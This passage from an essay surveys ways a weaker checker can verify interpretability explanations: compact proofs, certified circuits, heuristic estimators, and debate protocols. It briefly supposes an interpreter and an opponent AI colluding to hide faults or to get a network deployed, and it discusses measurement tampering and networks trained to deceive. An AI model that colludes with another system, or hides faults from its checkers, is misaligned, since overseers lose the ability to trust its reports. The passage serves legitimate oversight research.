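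A checker still has to trust that the opponent is independent of the interpreter. Suppose the interpreter earns 10 points if its hypothesis passes, and the opponent earns 6 for exposing a fault. If the opponent stays silent about a fault, the pair earns 10 points instead of 6, so both can gain by sharing the points. Raising the opponent's reward to 12 removes that incentive, but it doesn't help if the two systems have a goal other than points, such as getting a particular network deployed.

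Three lines of research try to give the checker firmer guarantees: proofs about the network's performance, estimates built from arguments, and debate.

### Proofs built from explanations

A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, so a proof would make an opponent unnecessary. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turned explanations of small transformers into proofs that the networks reach at least a certain accuracy. These proofs assume the worst values that the unexplained parts of a network could take, whereas causal scrubbing would resample those parts. A bad explanation therefore gives a low guarantee and never a falsely high one.

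The networks had one layer and one attention head. Given four numbers from 0 to 63, they had to output the largest. They did this by attending more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and copying whatever they attended to.

The obvious proof runs the network on all 64^4 inputs, or about 17 million. A shorter one uses the network's structure. To cover the list 9, 30, 63, 12, it checks only simpler lists with the same largest number and the same last number, in which either 9 or 30 fills the remaining places. If the network is right on those, the mathematics of attention guarantees that it is right on the mixture. Shorter proofs still rely on the full explanation and replace parts of the network with simple approximations. The table shows averages over 151 trained networks:

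| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with one part of the network approximated | about 2 million | 63.3% |
| The same approximation, with a cruder limit on its errors | about 2 million | 0.0003% |

The guarantee is about accuracy, and the explanation helps only by making the proof shorter. Running every input gives the best guarantee but explains nothing, so a checker judging an explanation has to consider both the guarantee and the length of the proof. Gross and colleagues found that, for proofs of similar length, more faithful explanations tended to give better guarantees, though the relationship was loose.

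A low guarantee doesn't show that an explanation is false either. The last two proofs in the table use the same approximation and differ only in how they bound the errors it leaves. Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of these errors as the main obstacle to applying the method more widely. Suppose a network adds up 10,000 independent errors, each 0.01 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. They mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 1. A proof that can't rule out that they all have the same sign has to allow for a total of 100. With more layers, the worst case can grow until the guarantee is worthless.

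The approach also needs a formal definition of the right answer. "The largest of four numbers" is easy to define, but nobody has a definition of "an honest reply" that a proof could use.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general scheme as a verifier, a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case guarantee. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that proofs of such guarantees have also worked for networks that do modular addition and related algebra. It identifies writing the proofs by hand as the main bottleneck for larger models. To get around this, it proposes basing the proof on a crosscoder, a tool trained to break a network's activations into simpler features.

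### Circuits with guarantees

Other researchers try to prove a claim about the circuit itself. The proofs of Hadad and colleagues show that a circuit's output stays close to the whole network's across a region of inputs. But several different circuits can pass such a test, as their toy example demonstrates. The network takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and combines six components by XOR:

x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ 0

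Equal terms cancel in pairs, so the output is always x₂. The first component alone is a circuit that matches the network on every input. The second and fourth components together form another, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. A checker can prove both circuits correct, although they share no components. The proof establishes that a circuit can produce the output, but not that the network produces it that way.

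*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a program called a solver to search for an input on which a circuit and a simple symbolic program make different decisions. The solver either finds such an input, which the checker can test immediately, or shows that none exists in the domain the researchers declared. When a circuit is too hard to encode for the solver, the paper proposes verifying a symbolic explanation of it instead.

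It also proposes replacing the original mechanism in the network with the symbolic program, then adjusting other parameters while keeping the program necessary for the behaviour. The explanation of the new mechanism is then true by construction, but it describes a modified network and doesn't explain how the original one worked.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove more limited statements about attention. They take a finding on a single input and calculate everything that could happen inside the transformer if that input changed slightly. They can then certify, for example, that the same few positions would still receive the most attention. A checker still has to decide whether attention to those positions explains the behaviour.

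All these guarantees hold only for the inputs, the circuit and the tolerance that somebody wrote down. *Certified Circuits* warns that people could mistake a certified explanation for a complete account of a model when it captures only part of the computation. The misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem raises the same problem, but mathematicians can usually agree on how a theorem should be stated, while researchers have no agreed way to state formally how a network does something.

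### Estimates instead of proofs

ARC, which funded the work on compact proofs, wants to use a best guess instead of the worst case. It proposes a heuristic estimator, an algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns an estimate. The estimator treats two things as independent unless an argument shows that they are related.

Suppose two activations, x and y, are each 1 or −1 equally often. With no other information, the estimator gives 0 as the average of x × y. If the interpreter points out that y always equals x, the estimate becomes 1. An explanation of a network is then a list of relationships that the estimator must use.

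The estimator handles errors that would make a proof's bound too loose to be useful. For the 10,000 unrelated errors of size 0.01, a proof has to allow for a total of 100, while the estimator gives a total of around 1. Gross and colleagues suggest typical-case guarantees like this as a possible way around the obstacle they found.

This approach gives up soundness. ARC's 2024 paper on iterated expectations argues that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, if it estimates a quantity at 5 but can predict from the same arguments that the true value is probably 1 higher, its estimate should have been 6. The requirement is sensible, but an estimator that meets it still can't adjust for arguments that an interpreter leaves out. The checker therefore needs a capable opponent to supply them, which brings back the problem of merging both sides' arguments.

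Presuming independence has some experimental support. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, 2024) estimates how often small transformers produce particular rare outputs. One method splits the final activations into two parts and treats them as independent, so that 1,000 runs can be recombined into a million artificial ones. It did better than plain sampling, but methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the rare output did better still. The experiment tested the presumption without any explanation from an interpreter, so it provides no evidence about cherry-picking.

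### Debate and interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a weak checker catches a powerful prover's false claims by asking questions the prover can't predict. A method Rūsiņš Freivalds introduced in the 1970s checks a claim that two large matrices multiply to give a third. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, repeating the multiplication takes about 137 billion operations. The checker can instead multiply all three matrices by a random list of zeros and ones and see whether the results agree, which takes about 100 million operations. Each round of this check misses a false claim with probability at most one half, so 20 rounds all miss it less than once in a million times.

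Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, so a checker could confirm much of the arithmetic behind a scrubbed loss without repeating the experiment, although rounding makes this harder in practice. This would leave the interpreter less room to lie about the score, but it would not detect a false hypothesis whose score was calculated honestly.

Debate extends the idea to claims that don't reduce to arithmetic. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue before a weaker judge. In one experiment, the judge saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Letting two debaters choose the pixels raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

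For a circuit claim, the interpreter would split the explanation into smaller claims about individual components, and the opponent would pick one to dispute. They would repeat this until the claim is small enough for the checker to test. If each claim splits into ten, six rounds are enough to reach any of a million small claims. Circuit claims suit this format fairly well because the smallest ones can be about single activations, which the checker can compute.

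Debate can fail when the opponent knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020. Suppose an interpreter splits a false claim into 100 smaller ones, exactly one of which is false. An opponent who can't tell which one it is and picks at random has a 1% chance of finding it. The interpreter, who may not know where the mistake is either, wins the other 99% of the time.

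*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, 2025) addresses this by requiring the opponent only to give each smaller claim a probability, not to find the mistake. The interpreter then picks a claim and argues that its probability is too high or too low. In the example, the opponent can give every claim 99%. A claim picked at random is true 99% of the time, so an interpreter who can't locate the mistake has nothing to gain by objecting. An interpreter who could show that all 100 claims were true could pick any of them and argue that 99% is too low.

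The protocol's guarantee covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. An explanation with 1,000 steps that must all be right is not stable. If the opponent gives each step a 99.9% probability, the conclusion's probability drops to 37%, and the interpreter would have to prove that the opponent's estimates are off by a tenth of a percentage point. A detailed explanation of a large network could easily be unstable in this way, unless parts of it can fail without changing the conclusion.

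The guarantee is also about the computing power each side needs, and training might still produce an opponent that plays badly. No published study appears to have tested prover-estimator debate on a circuit claim.

### Whether the score is worth having

In 2022, Redwood Research thought an adversarial process would probably solve the known problems with causal scrubbing, and expected the method to be a big part of its future interpretability work. One early commenter liked the idea but worried that it set the bar too high for what counts as a real circuit.

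In the later comment about being confused by the scores, Buck Shlegeris found it plausible that the explanations tested so far were good enough for making AI systems safe, and also plausible that they were too incomplete to be useful. Shlegeris proposed keeping the score as a target when searching for explanations, but judging the results by whether they help with some other task. Shlegeris compared this to training language models, where developers minimise prediction error on web text but judge the model by what it can do.

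In a later review, Shlegeris still called the metric the most reasonable one available by a wide margin, but said the main contribution was negative results, which had led the team to abandon interpretability research within months. Shlegeris believed that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy models and that nobody would, so measuring faithfulness no longer seemed very important. Shlegeris recommended testing methods on downstream tasks such as measurement tampering detection, noticing when an AI system has made sensors show success that it didn't achieve.

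Another researcher replied that causal scrubbing had worked reasonably well on small models. That researcher had used it to check an explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic, and the explanation held up quite well. Others had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to two interpretability challenges. Shlegeris accepted that causal scrubbing had some uses.

The two positions are compatible. The successes are on networks small enough for people to understand almost completely, while Shlegeris was writing about larger ones. Explanations of larger networks may get poor scores simply because those explanations are not yet good.

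For a weaker checker, the best argument for downstream tasks is that the results are often easy to verify. For example, the false claim that the review classifier classifies by topic recovered 100% of the loss on a narrow dataset, but it also implies that the network will label a negative film review positive. The checker can write such a review and see that the prediction is wrong, without understanding the network's internals.

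Downstream tasks test whether an explanation is useful, and a false explanation can be useful on the tasks someone thought to include. They also require cases where the checker already knows the right answer. For example, researchers can train a network to deceive and see whether an interpreter's method reveals the deception. Success is evidence that the method works on deliberately trained deception, but a checker who relies on it for another network has to trust that deception would look similar inside that network if it arose without deliberate training.
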